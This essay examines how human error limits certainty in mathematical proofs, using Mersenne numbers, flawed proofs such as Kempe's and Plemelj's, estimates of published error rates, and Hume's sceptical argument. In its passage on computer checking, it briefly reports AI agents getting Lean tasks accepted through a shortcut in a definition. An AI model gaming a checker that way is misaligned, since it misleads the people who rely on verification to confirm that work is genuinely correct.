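# Human error and the certainty of mathematical proofs, with and without computer checking

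## Proof, certainty and the argument from human error

A mathematical proof is an argument from accepted starting points to a conclusion. Anyone who accepts the starting points and finds every step correct must also accept the conclusion. Philosophers have long taken mathematics as the model of certain knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) includes Plato and Descartes among its examples. Yet people write and check proofs, and they make mistakes in both tasks. Machines have taken over some of the checking since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computer. Proof assistants, which are programs that verify a proof step by step, can now check an entire argument, though people build these programs and decide what they check.

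According to the argument from human error, these facts show that nobody reaches complete certainty about a theorem, with or without computers, and that mathematicians earn their confidence much as scientists do.

### Mersenne's number

In 1644 the French monk Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents *n* for which, he stated, 2^n − 1 is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. The list included 67. In fact 2^67 − 1 is composite, a product of smaller numbers:

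2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole published these factors in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903). After a search through sixteen million candidates found no factor, he looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, and found 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783². The difference of the two roots is one factor and their sum is the other. Anyone can confirm the multiplication by hand. The number was always composite, so the belief in 1644 that it was prime was mistaken.

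Accounts of the episode often credit Cole with the refutation as well, but the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had already proved 2^67 − 1 composite, in 1876 according to University of Connecticut lecture slides (UConn, 2018). His method does not produce the factors. Lucas later wrote in a book that his calculations indicated that both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite. He was right about the first but wrong about the second, which R. E. Powers proved prime in 1911.

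Mersenne had no proof. In *Mersenne's Numbers*, Archibald traces the claim about 67 to a rule that Mersenne stated in 1647, that 2^p − 1 is prime if the prime p exceeds an even power of 2 by 3 or less. The rule is false, but 67 fits it, since 67 is 2^6 + 3. Mersenne also wrote that "all time would not suffice for the test" of whether a number of 15 or 20 digits is prime, and 2^67 − 1 has 21. His mistake shows how a mathematical belief can go wrong when nobody has checked it. Lucas's mistake about 89 is more troubling, because he reported his result after long calculations.

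In a third case from the same family of numbers, P. Seelhoff published a proof in 1886 that 2^61 − 1 is prime. The number is prime, but Cole judged the proof "hardly satisfactory" and verified the result with his own computation. A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, which matters a good deal for how much doubt the flaw should cause.

### Three meanings of certainty

People who call a theorem certain may mean that it could not have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* calls this objective certainty. The proposition that 2^67 − 1 is composite has it, and since it is a property of the proposition, no mistake by Mersenne or Lucas could affect it.

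Certainty may also mean a person's feeling of conviction. Someone can be convinced of something false, or convinced without good reason of something true.

In its third meaning, certainty is a credence of exactly 1, where a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring credences by bets. Your credence in a proposition is 0.8 if 80 cents seems to you a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar when the proposition is true. Someone with a credence of 1 would pay the whole dollar. Under the standard rule for revising probabilities, no later evidence can lower a credence of 1. A person who gave Mersenne's claim a credence of 1 could not, by that rule, have lowered it after seeing Cole's multiplication.

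The argument from human error is about what credence a person's evidence for a theorem supports, and whether that credence is ever 1. It is compatible with theorems being necessarily true, and it does not predict how convinced mathematicians feel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes judging the risk of error in a mathematical belief by how reliably the person's way of forming beliefs leads to truth. This is meant to answer the worry that if a theorem could not have been false, a belief in it could not have been mistaken, however careless the believer. If a method has given true beliefs 90% of the time, the next belief it yields has a 90% chance of being true, even if that belief is a necessary truth. For example, a pupil who gets nine sums in ten right deserves 90% trust on the next one, although its answer is not a matter of chance.

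A person or a method is fallible if it can be mistaken; theorems are neither fallible nor infallible. Calibration is the match between credences and frequencies, so about 99% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 99% are true. Mersenne's list is a small example. Mathematicians already knew the cases up to 19. Beyond those he listed 31, 67, 127 and 257, but only 31 and 127 give primes. If he was sure of all four, he was right about half of them.

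### The argument

Mathematicians usually publish informal proofs, which are written in mathematical prose to convince trained readers and leave out routine steps. In a formal derivation, every step follows from stated axioms (the starting assumptions) by a stated rule, so a machine can check it. Proof assistants such as Lean check formal derivations, and the component that accepts or rejects them, the kernel, is small enough for people to audit. The argument from human error has four premises.

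1. A person who believes a theorem relies on some person or some machine having checked a proof of it.
2. Every checker sometimes errs.
3. Confidence in a theorem should not exceed what the reliability of the checking, together with any other evidence, supports.
4. A computer check has faults of its own, and people write its input and read its output.

Conclusion: nobody reaches certainty about a theorem, with or without computers, and mathematicians earn confidence as scientists do.

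An author who rereads her own pages relies on checking, as does a student who trusts a journal. Mathematicians do not normally accept other grounds for belief, such as a pattern that holds in every case tried, as establishing a theorem. The history of Mersenne's numbers suggests they are right to be strict. The Italian mathematician Pietro Cataldi showed that the exponents 13, 17 and 19 give primes by trying every possible prime divisor up to each number's square root. He then stated that 23, 29, 31 and 37 also give primes, but only 31 does, according to PrimePages' *Mersenne Primes*.

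The general claim that every checker makes mistakes, even an eminent mathematician, is hard to dispute. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky realised in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false. The argument from human error requires only an error rate above zero, but if the rate were one in a trillion, its conclusion would be true and have no practical importance.

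Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether the fallibility of checkers limits confidence in mathematical results. On a traditional view, only a genuine proof can justify a mathematical belief, and it does so completely because it guarantees its conclusion. A mathematician with a defective proof simply made a mistake and was never justified. The philosopher Haim Gaifman, quoted in the online essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, gave Mersenne's number as an example and held that there is nothing of philosophical interest to say about such failures. The essay argues instead that any error rate above zero limits how confident people can become in conclusions that depend on mathematics.

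I think *Proofs for a Price* (De Toffoli, 2024) gives a decisive reply to the traditional view, if we grant that justification must be able to guide the believer.

At a given moment, a sound argument and a subtly flawed one look the same to a competent reader. Silvia De Toffoli coined the term "simil-proof" for an argument that meets a mathematical community's standards and passes for a proof, whether or not it is one. One example is Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century argument for the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found the gap. It is hard to call Kempe irrational during those years, so a person can have good reasons for a mathematical belief without having a proof. A genuine proof guarantees its conclusion, but this guarantee is of limited use because the believer may be wrong about whether the proof is genuine.

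Computer checking changes the judgement people must make about a proof but does not remove the need for it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as seventeen million lines of Lean. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified both statement and proof. No journal referee took part. By Fukui's account, trust in the proof rested instead on the formal statement, the library's definitions and the kernel.

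People write both the verifier and the formal statement. The polemical *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) calls a verifier "a piece of software written by fallible humans". A machine can also confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms even if the statement doesn't say what its writer meant. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. Another mechanical check cannot settle whether a formal statement matches the informal question because, as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out, the check would need a formal version of the question to compare with, and somebody would have to judge that version too.

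### Putting numbers on the doubt

Probability theory shows how doubt about a proof carries over to the theorem. Write T for the theorem, and call the proof sound if it has no error that matters. Then

P(T) = P(T | proof sound) · P(sound) + P(T | proof flawed) · P(flawed)

where P(T | proof sound) means the probability of T given that the proof is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same identity to estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if so. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

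For a theorem, take a 95% chance that the proof is sound and an 80% chance that T is true even if it is not. A sound proof makes T true, granting the axioms, so

P(T) = 1 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99

The remaining doubt of 1% is the 5% chance of a flaw multiplied by the 20% chance that T is false in that case. Credence in a theorem can therefore be well above credence in its proof, as Seelhoff's true result about 2^61 − 1 suggests. The 80% reflects other evidence for T, such as cases that people have worked out or its fit with established results. For a surprising theorem with little such evidence, the figure might be 10%, and P(T) would be 95.5%, barely above the 95% credence in the proof.

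A second proof helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each proof is 95% likely to be sound, the probability that both are flawed is 0.0025. If T still has an 80% chance of being true in that case, P(T) rises to 99.95%. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that an independent argument reduces doubt but never removes it. Human checkers may be less independent than the calculation assumes because, as De Toffoli notes, they are likely to share cognitive shortcomings.

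### Two conclusions in one

The argument concludes that confidence in mathematical proofs has a limit and that mathematics resembles science. The first claim could be true without the second, and the four premises bear directly on the first. If the premises are true, no one's evidence supports a credence of exactly 1, though they don't rule out a credence extremely close to 1.

Philosophers call a belief a priori if its justification does not rely on sense experience as evidence, and empirical if observation justifies it and further observation could overturn it. Someone who adds a column of figures in her head can make a mistake, and should allow for that, but she has not observed anything in the world that bears on the sum. Her answer may therefore be both fallible and a priori. Whether reliance on colleagues or computers makes a theorem empirical is a long-running dispute, and human error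 alone does not settle it.

Lucas reported in 1877 that he had verified that 2^127 − 1 is prime, but admitted that he had done so only once. E. Fauquembergue independently repeated the check in 1914 and confirmed the result. This looks very much like the replication of an experiment. But repeating an experiment also tests whether nature behaves the same way on another occasion, whereas Fauquembergue was checking only Lucas's arithmetic.

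## How often accepted proofs turn out to be wrong

The second premise of the argument from human error is that every checker sometimes errs. The history of mathematics contains many examples, but they do not all justify the same amount of doubt. Sometimes the proof is wrong but the theorem is true, and somebody later finds a correct proof. In other cases the theorem itself is false, and everyone who relied on it believed something untrue.

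Granting the axioms, a false theorem always has a flawed proof, so the identity for P(T) gives

P(T is false) = P(proof flawed) · P(T is false | proof flawed)

Suppose 30% of the published proofs in one branch of mathematics contain a serious flaw, but only one flawed proof in a hundred has a false conclusion. Then 0.3% of the theorems in that branch are false. If only 2% of the proofs in another branch contain a serious flaw, but half of these have false conclusions, then 1% of its theorems are false, more than three times the rate in the first. Someone who wants to apply theorems without reading the proofs should prefer the first branch, even though more of its proofs are flawed.

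### Flawed proofs of true theorems

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kempe published a proof in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood constructed a map on which Kempe's method of recolouring fails. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, which Julius Petersen showed to be wrong in 1891. The theorem is true, so people who trusted Kempe's proof were right about the theorem, but for a bad reason. Part of his argument was sound and is enough to prove that five colours suffice for any map.

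*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* includes a story told by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota about the papers of David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the early twentieth century. When colleagues prepared Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. Over three years, she fixed all the papers without major changes to any theorem, except for one late paper that nobody could fix. In it Hilbert claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms cannot refute this hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Rota's story is an anecdote with no count of the errors, so it only suggests how often theorems turn out to be true when their published proofs are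 wrong.

Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that mathematicians sometimes accept a proof on trust. The theorem says that x^n + y^n = z^n has no positive whole-number solutions when n is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in three lectures in June 1993. Granville (2023), who was in the audience, recalls in *Accepted Proofs* that the experts accepted the claim before they had seen a manuscript, because Wiles had a strong record and his plan looked feasible. As he filled in the details, one part failed, and he withdrew the claim. He repaired the argument with his former student Richard Taylor and published it in 1995.

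A wrong proof of a true theorem can go unnoticed for a very long time because there are no counterexamples to reveal the error. Isaac Newton solved a probability problem correctly by listing the cases, and he also reached the same answer through a more abstract argument that was wrong. The historian Stephen Stigler remarked that Newton's readers were still missing the mistake more than 250 years later.

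### Flawed proofs of false theorems

In 1908 the Slovenian mathematician Josip Plemelj claimed to solve the 21st problem on Hilbert's list. The problem concerns differential equations that break down at certain points. If you follow a solution around such a point and return to where you started, it may have turned into a different solution. Hilbert asked whether every possible pattern of such changes comes from some equation of a particular kind, called Fuchsian. Plemelj answered yes, and he died in 1967 believing he had solved the problem. In 1989 Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample.

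Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson published a paper indicating that it was wrong. Voevodsky checked the details for years and still believed the result until the autumn of 2013, according to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*. He and Kapranov had proved the theorem in all the difficult cases, but it was false in a simple case that they had never checked.

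Gödel made a similar mistake on a step that seemed too easy to need work. In 1933 he proved that a mechanical method can settle every question in a certain class of logical formulas. In the last sentence of the paper, he asserted that the same proof would work for a larger class that also includes formulas with an equals sign. In the mid-1960s Stål Aanderaa showed that the proof does not carry over, and in 1982 Warren Goldfarb showed that no such method exists for the larger class.

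Journals with demanding referees have also published such mistakes. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss published papers on topology in several leading journals, including *Annals of Mathematics*. The mathematician Nikolai Mnev found a mistake in the *Annals* paper that invalidated its main result. He told Biss and other experts privately, waited four years for a correction and then posted his findings publicly, because he worried that others would build on the work. In 2017 another journal retracted a 2002 paper by Biss on the grounds that its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results false.

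### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture has attracted false proofs since the nineteenth century, and their errors are unusually varied. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point, such as (x, y, z), to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near there. The conjecture is that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

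In 1884 Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable version of the Jacobian conjecture and believed he had proved it, as Rodríguez Díaz (2025) discovered in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*. Most of Kraus's argument holds up with some modern repairs. But near the end he needed to show that a certain quantity does not vanish "at infinity", and he used the derivative of 1/s^m at s = 0, which does not exist because the function blows up there. According to Rodríguez Díaz, this difficulty is still the main obstacle for geometric approaches to the conjecture.

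According to van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, mathematicians long traced the Jacobian Conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller, who posed it as a question in 1939. According to remarks in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, however, Keller claimed a proof, and mathematicians treated the statement as a theorem for years. The same remarks report that Beniamino Segre published three wrong proofs, Claude Chevalley reviewed a wrong proof and judged it correct, and Igor Shafarevich used the conjecture as an established fact. In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin constructed a map that meets the condition on the determinant but has no inverse. His map is not polynomial, so it did not disprove the conjecture, but it showed that the proofs then in circulation were wrong. Any argument that would also apply to Vitushkin's map must contain a mistake,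 even if nobody has found it yet.

False proofs continued to appear. *The complete solution to Bass Generalized Jacobian Conjecture* (2012) refutes several, including a published theorem by Hamet Seydi and a paper by Susumu Oda that went through 33 versions between 2003 and 2007.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote it out as the map that takes (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

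(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand with fractions. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes more work by hand, but computer algebra software finds it at once.

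Readers can check the example themselves, as they can Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1, without trusting the person or machine that found it. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, later derived essentially the same map using only elementary algebra. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) constructs counterexamples in every higher dimension.

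The two-variable case is still open, so we don't yet know whether Kraus's flawed proof was of a true statement, like Kempe's, or a false one, like Plemelj's. Oda's main theorem covered spaces of every dimension, so it is false.

### What referees check

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks one or more specialists to referee it. Granville, a number theorist who has edited several journals, says that expert referees recognise the standard parts of an argument and concentrate on whatever differs from earlier proofs, although many people outside mathematics imagine that they verify every line. He recently spent weeks on a 104-page paper without feeling that he had to check every detail, because he trusted the authors' technical skill. Less expert readers may follow each line more dutifully and still miss a common type of mistake, in which an author quotes a known result but overlooks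 an assumption stated many pages earlier in the source. By general agreement, the author is responsible for the paper's correctness.

Voevodsky concluded from his own case that readers hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others they know to be correct.

According to Granville, errors in important results usually come to light when another researcher uses the result and deduces something wrong or suspicious. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a major advance on small gaps between primes. They had written out the new part of the argument in detail but only sketched some technical lemmas, which other mathematicians believed because they resembled known ones. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then developed the method further and found that it implied infinitely many pairs of primes at most 16 apart. This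 was so close to the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by 2, that they rechecked the argument. They found a counterexample to one of the sketched lemmas, which holds in low dimensions but fails in high ones. Goldston and Yildirim repaired the work with János Pintz, and later mathematicians built on it to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246.

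Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was too long and relied on too much computer calculation for referees to check in the usual way. According to the conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Wu-Yi Hsiang had published an incomplete proof in 1993, and Hales announced his in 1998. *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. In 2003 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

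Hales was dissatisfied with this outcome and organised a formal proof, which a large team completed in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) puts the labour at about 20 work-years and the length of the result at about 500,000 lines. The formal proof supports the referees' belief in the theorem, but it does not show that 99% was the right figure, since a single success is compatible with almost any level of confidence. The figure does show that experts who had spent years on a proof and found no fatal error could still put the chance of one at about 1%.

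### Estimates of the error rate

Mathematicians' guesses about how many papers are wrong differ by a factor of about fifty. The highest comes from Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal of short reviews of new papers. According to the mathematician Richard Hamming, Boas said that most of the new results were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Boas saw an unusual number of papers, but his remark is an impression that Hamming passed on, and neither of them seems to have kept a tally. The remark also doesn't establish how often a theorem with a bad proof was true. If half of the proofs were sound, those results had to be true, so most results could be true even if few of the others were. If "most" meant 95%, though, nine in ten theorems with bad proofs were true.

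The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who argues for more rigorous and machine-checked proofs, passed on an acquaintance's guess of one in three papers. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, asked a mathematician friend about serious flaws and was told that far fewer papers had them. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes this reply with a figure of 1% in brackets, but the wording leaves unclear whether the friend meant 1% or much less than 1%. The people making these guesses may also have counted different things, since counting every step that needs repair gives a far higher number than counting only papers that can't be repaired.

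Voevodsky's record at least gives a rate of known errors. According to Nautilus, he knew of errors in two of his roughly 60 papers, or about 3%. One was the false 1990 theorem. The other was smaller, and he proved the same theorems another way. But he was one of the most closely read mathematicians of his generation, and it still took 23 years to settle that the 1990 theorem was false. An obscure author could have no known errors simply because nobody looked.

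*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* is a collection of anecdotes, and it reports that little else is available on how often published proofs are wrong or how the rate varies between fields. Counting retractions would not give these rates, because errors are also handled in other ways. Taussky-Todd corrected Hilbert's errors in a reprint, and Voevodsky put a warning beside the 1990 paper in his list of publications. Other authors issue patches or quietly change their papers.

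Counts of known errors also depend on how people find them. Researchers look hardest at results that matter to them, so they find a larger share of the errors in famous theorems than in unread ones. Granville guesses that many errors in published work remain undiscovered. Flawed proofs are also easier to detect when the theorem is false than when it is true, as the case of Newton suggests. Suppose 100 papers have flawed proofs and 10 of their theorems are false. If readers detect half of the flaws behind false theorems but only a tenth of the others, they will find 5 flawed proofs of false theorems and 9 of true ones. False theorems would then account for 36% of the known flawed proofs, when the real share is 10%.

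Formalization could in principle give a better count, since it forces someone to work through every step, including the ones referees skip. It has already exposed errors in accepted results. One example concerns Bloom filters, compact data structures that programs use to test whether an item belongs to a set, with occasional false positives. The widely cited formula for the false positive rate was incorrect, and over 30 years people published corrections, then corrections of those corrections, until researchers worked through the analysis in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq).

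Until recently, formalizing proofs was too slow for a survey of the literature. Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language, has changed this. According to Hales, Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, and a project that Jared Lichtman launched in September 2026 aims to translate all known mathematics. To measure the error rate, researchers would have to record where the original arguments failed. If a system fills a gap without reporting it, the result is a correct formal proof with no record of the mistake. If the system fails to produce a proof, the fault may lie in the paper or in the system.

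The available figures therefore cannot establish an error rate for published proofs, but they do show that the rate is large enough to matter. No one could have collected so many cases if referees missed only one error in a trillion papers. The rate must be much lower for a theorem that thousands of people have used and re-proved than for a new paper that two referees have read.

### Why theorems survive bad proofs

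Many theorems turn out to be true even though their original proofs were wrong, partly because mathematicians seldom choose statements to prove at random. They test a statement on cases they can work out and check whether it fits what is already known. Trying to find a proof tests it further. Erik Zeeman spent almost ten years trying to prove a conjecture about knots, then one day tried to prove the opposite and succeeded within hours.

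These habits filter out many false statements before anyone claims a proof. If 95 of 100 theorems are true and a fifth of the true ones have seriously flawed proofs, there are 19 flawed proofs of true theorems and 5 of false ones. So 19 of the 24 flawed proofs, or 79%, have true conclusions. If the authors were more careless and made serious mistakes in 57 of the 95 proofs, the share would rise to 57 out of 62, or 92%. So when most flawed proofs have true conclusions, the reason can be good judgement combined with careless writing. According to Rota, mathematicians used to joke that the topologist Solomon Lefschetz never gave a completely correct proof and never made a wrong guess.

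The calculation also shows that finding a flaw in a proof makes the theorem less likely to be true, even when the theorem usually is true despite the flaw. Before anyone finds the flaw, the chance that one of these theorems is true is 95%. Afterwards it is 79% for the more careful authors and 92% for the careless ones.

Many flaws also affect only one part of a proof. Granville calls a good proof plan robust, meaning that when one step fails, a simple change can usually fix the proof. Referees rely on this when they report a problem but say they don't need to see the revised paper. Wiles needed more than a simple change to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he kept the overall plan.

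When a proof turns out to be wrong, mathematicians decide whether the repaired theorem counts as the same one. They may add a condition or narrow a definition and keep the theorem's name, so some theorems' survival is less impressive than it looks. In other cases, the standard of proof has changed. In the first proposition of the *Elements*, Euclid draws two circles and assumes that they cross, which his axioms do not guarantee. Hilbert supplied stronger axioms in 1899, and Euclid's theorems stood. Counting this as a flawed proof makes the survival rate look higher, although no reader of Euclid's time would have recognised a mistake.

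Mathematicians sometimes guess correctly whether a conjecture is true. Van den Essen suggested in 1997 that the Jacobian conjecture might hold in two dimensions and fail in general. Tzuong-Tsieng Moh made the same guess a year later, as did Edward Formanek in 2011, and the conjecture has since been proved false in general. But sometimes a whole research community guesses wrong. In the 1970s and 1980s topologists found that certain unusual shapes, manifolds with Arf-Kervaire invariant 1, exist in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Many were confident that the pattern continued and built a large body of conjectures on it. In 2009 Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel proved that no such shapes exist in dimension 254 or above.

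Sandberg suspects that mathematicians' intuition for what is true works only in the areas where they developed it, and he and his friends agreed that results in logic, geometry and calculus differ in how fragile they are. If so, the chance that a theorem is true even though its proof is flawed has to be estimated separately for each field. The 80% estimate that suits a conjecture with many worked cases would be far too high for a claim about dimensions that nobody has explored.

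## Whether doubt grows with the length of a proof

The longer a proof is, the more chances its author and referees have to make a mistake. If every step adds a little doubt, a proof with thousands of steps should leave its readers with almost no confidence, yet mathematicians trust many proofs of that length. The philosopher David Hume published an early form of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). His doubts were about the reasoner rather than the steps of a proof, and he concluded that reason, left to itself, would destroy every belief.

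### Hume's argument

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume grants that the rules of mathematics are "certain and infallible" but says that people often depart from them when applying them. He concludes that people should treat their own reason as a cause that usually produces truth but sometimes fails, and should trust a result according to their past record and how complicated the question is. In this way, he writes, "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

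Hume gives two examples from ordinary practice. A mathematician's confidence in a new result cannot be complete at first, because it grows each time he goes over the proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. Merchants don't rely on the certainty of numbers either, and structure their accounts to give them more security than the accountant's skill alone would.

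Hume then extends the point to the simplest sums. Everyone agrees, he says, that the result of a very long addition is only probable. But a long addition consists of short ones, and if every short one were certain, the total would be certain too. He concludes that even the sum of two single numbers is only probable. This goes too far, because the uncertainty in the total might come from copying figures from one line to the next. Someone can be sure that 2 + 3 = 5 and still lose her place in a column of two hundred figures.

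After arguing that people should allow for their own mistakes, Hume claims that they should also allow for mistakes in that allowance. Suppose a reasoner estimates that she is right 95% of the time. She could be mistaken about that, so she must judge how well she estimates her reliability, then judge that judgement, and so on for ever. Hume holds that each new doubt weakens the original belief, even if the new judgement is favourable, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

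Hume did not expect anyone to lose their beliefs by repeatedly doubting their own judgment. He thought nature makes people judge, just as it makes them breathe and feel. After one or two rounds of self-examination, he argued, the mind is straining too hard for further doubts to have much effect. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling and custom than on reasoning. But he said he could find no error in the sceptical argument.

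### Whether repeated doubt destroys belief

Hume's stated reason is that nothing finite can survive an endless series of decreases. Whether this is true depends on the size of the decreases. If each round removes 1% of the remaining confidence, the fraction left after *n* rounds is 0.99^n. This drops below one half at the 69th round and approaches zero. But suppose the first doubt removes 1%, the next removes a hundredth of 1%, and each later one is a hundred times smaller than the one before. Then the fraction left after infinitely many rounds is

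0.99 × 0.9999 × 0.999999 × … ≈ 0.9899

so 98.99% of the original confidence survives.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid made the same objection in 1785, pointing out that infinitely many shrinking quantities can have a finite sum. The philosopher Robert Fogelin answered on Hume's behalf that the argument only needs the chance of error to stay above some fixed minimum. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican finds this answer reasonable, because people would soon reach judgements about their own judgements that they could not make with anything like 100% confidence.

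A better objection is that the doubts should not be multiplied together. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, take their title from the philosopher David Stove's verdict on Hume's argument. They consider someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the claim that this total is correct, and B the claim that A is probably true, given how well the person calculates. Several well-known commentators calculated the probability of A as P(A | B) × P(B), which leaves out the possibility that A is true and B false. The law of total probability adds a second term for that possibility.

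Suppose A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false. A person who is sure of B gives A a credence of 0.9. Now let her doubt B in the same way, because B depends on a further claim C about her judgement, with the same two probabilities. If she is sure of C, then B has a probability of 0.9, and

P(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86

Doubting C as well lowers P(A) to 0.844. Each new doubt has 40% of the effect of the one before, and the credence settles at 5/6, or about 83%. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 and the person starts with a credence of 0.5, further rounds of doubt raise her credence towards 60%. The simple product is correct only when A is certain to be false if B is false. This almost never holds for a mathematical claim, since someone who calculates badly still sometimes gets the right answer.

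Losing trust in a judge also does not make the judge's verdict likely to be false. Suppose a mathematician thought a conjecture 80% likely to be true before anyone had a proof, and her own check of a proof then raises this to 99%. If she later decides that there is a 10% chance that her checking was worthless, her credence should be

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971

If she stops trusting her checking altogether, her credence goes back to 80%, because a worthless check is no evidence either way. For the answer to a long sum, the starting credence is close to zero, since the total could be any of thousands of numbers. Someone who completely distrusted her own arithmetic would have almost no confidence in 500,500, but no more in any other total.

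Millican argues that zero on Hume's scale of belief means having no opinion, rather than being sure that a claim is false. On this reading, the strength of the evidence is the number of successes minus the number of failures, divided by the total. For example, 19 right answers and 1 wrong one give 0.9, and 10 of each give 0. The "total extinction of belief" is then complete indecision. David Owen similarly reads Hume as presenting a sceptic's argument, not claiming to know that everything is false. Even so, endless doubt leads to indecision only if each round removes a substantial part of what the evidence had added, and Hume does not show that it does.

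### Whether anyone has to keep doubting

Reid also objected that a favourable judgement about one's own reliability should strengthen a belief, not weaken it, and D. G. C. MacNabb made the same objection in the twentieth century. If a student guesses that she has solved 95% of her equations correctly, then looks up her marks and finds that the figure is 97%, she has a reason to be more confident in her latest answer. Hume says that the second judgement must weaken the first because it is "founded only on probability", but he gives no argument for this. Millican suggests that Hume may have had in mind a message passed from person to person, where each extra messenger can only make it less reliable. Checking one's own work is often more like calling another witness, whose testimony can strengthen the belief.

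Defenders of Hume reply that there is no good place to stop assessing one's own judgement. According to William Morris, a person who assesses her judgement once and then refuses to assess that assessment is being dogmatic. Millican answers with the example of someone who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. If she has solved 95% of such equations correctly, she should pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake. If she doubts the 95%, she can go back to her records and count again. She gains nothing by estimating how good she is at estimating her reliability, because she has no record of such estimates, and higher-level judgements would have no evidence behind them either.

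Millican allows one exception. If she had often estimated her reliability before and later found that her estimates were three percentage points too high, she should lower her estimate from 95% to 92% and pay up to $80. She would still have no reason to change her answer to the equation. He adds that Hume's method contradicts itself, because it starts from the rule that people should judge their reasoning by its past success and ends with the conclusion that someone with an excellent record should believe nothing.

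Annette Baier and Morris read the argument as Hume's demonstration of what would follow from other philosophers' view of reason, not as his own position. Millican disagrees, because Hume writes as if the reasoning is sound and only human nature prevents people from following it. Hume left the argument out of the new account of his philosophy that he published in 1748, and Millican thinks Hume had seen that it was faulty. Although Reid criticized the argument, *Scepticism with regard to Reason* notes that he agreed with Hume in the end that reason cannot be defended by reason.

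Hume's first claim, that people should allow for their own record of mistakes, still holds despite these objections, but it does not imply the loss of all belief.

### Errors in a chain of steps

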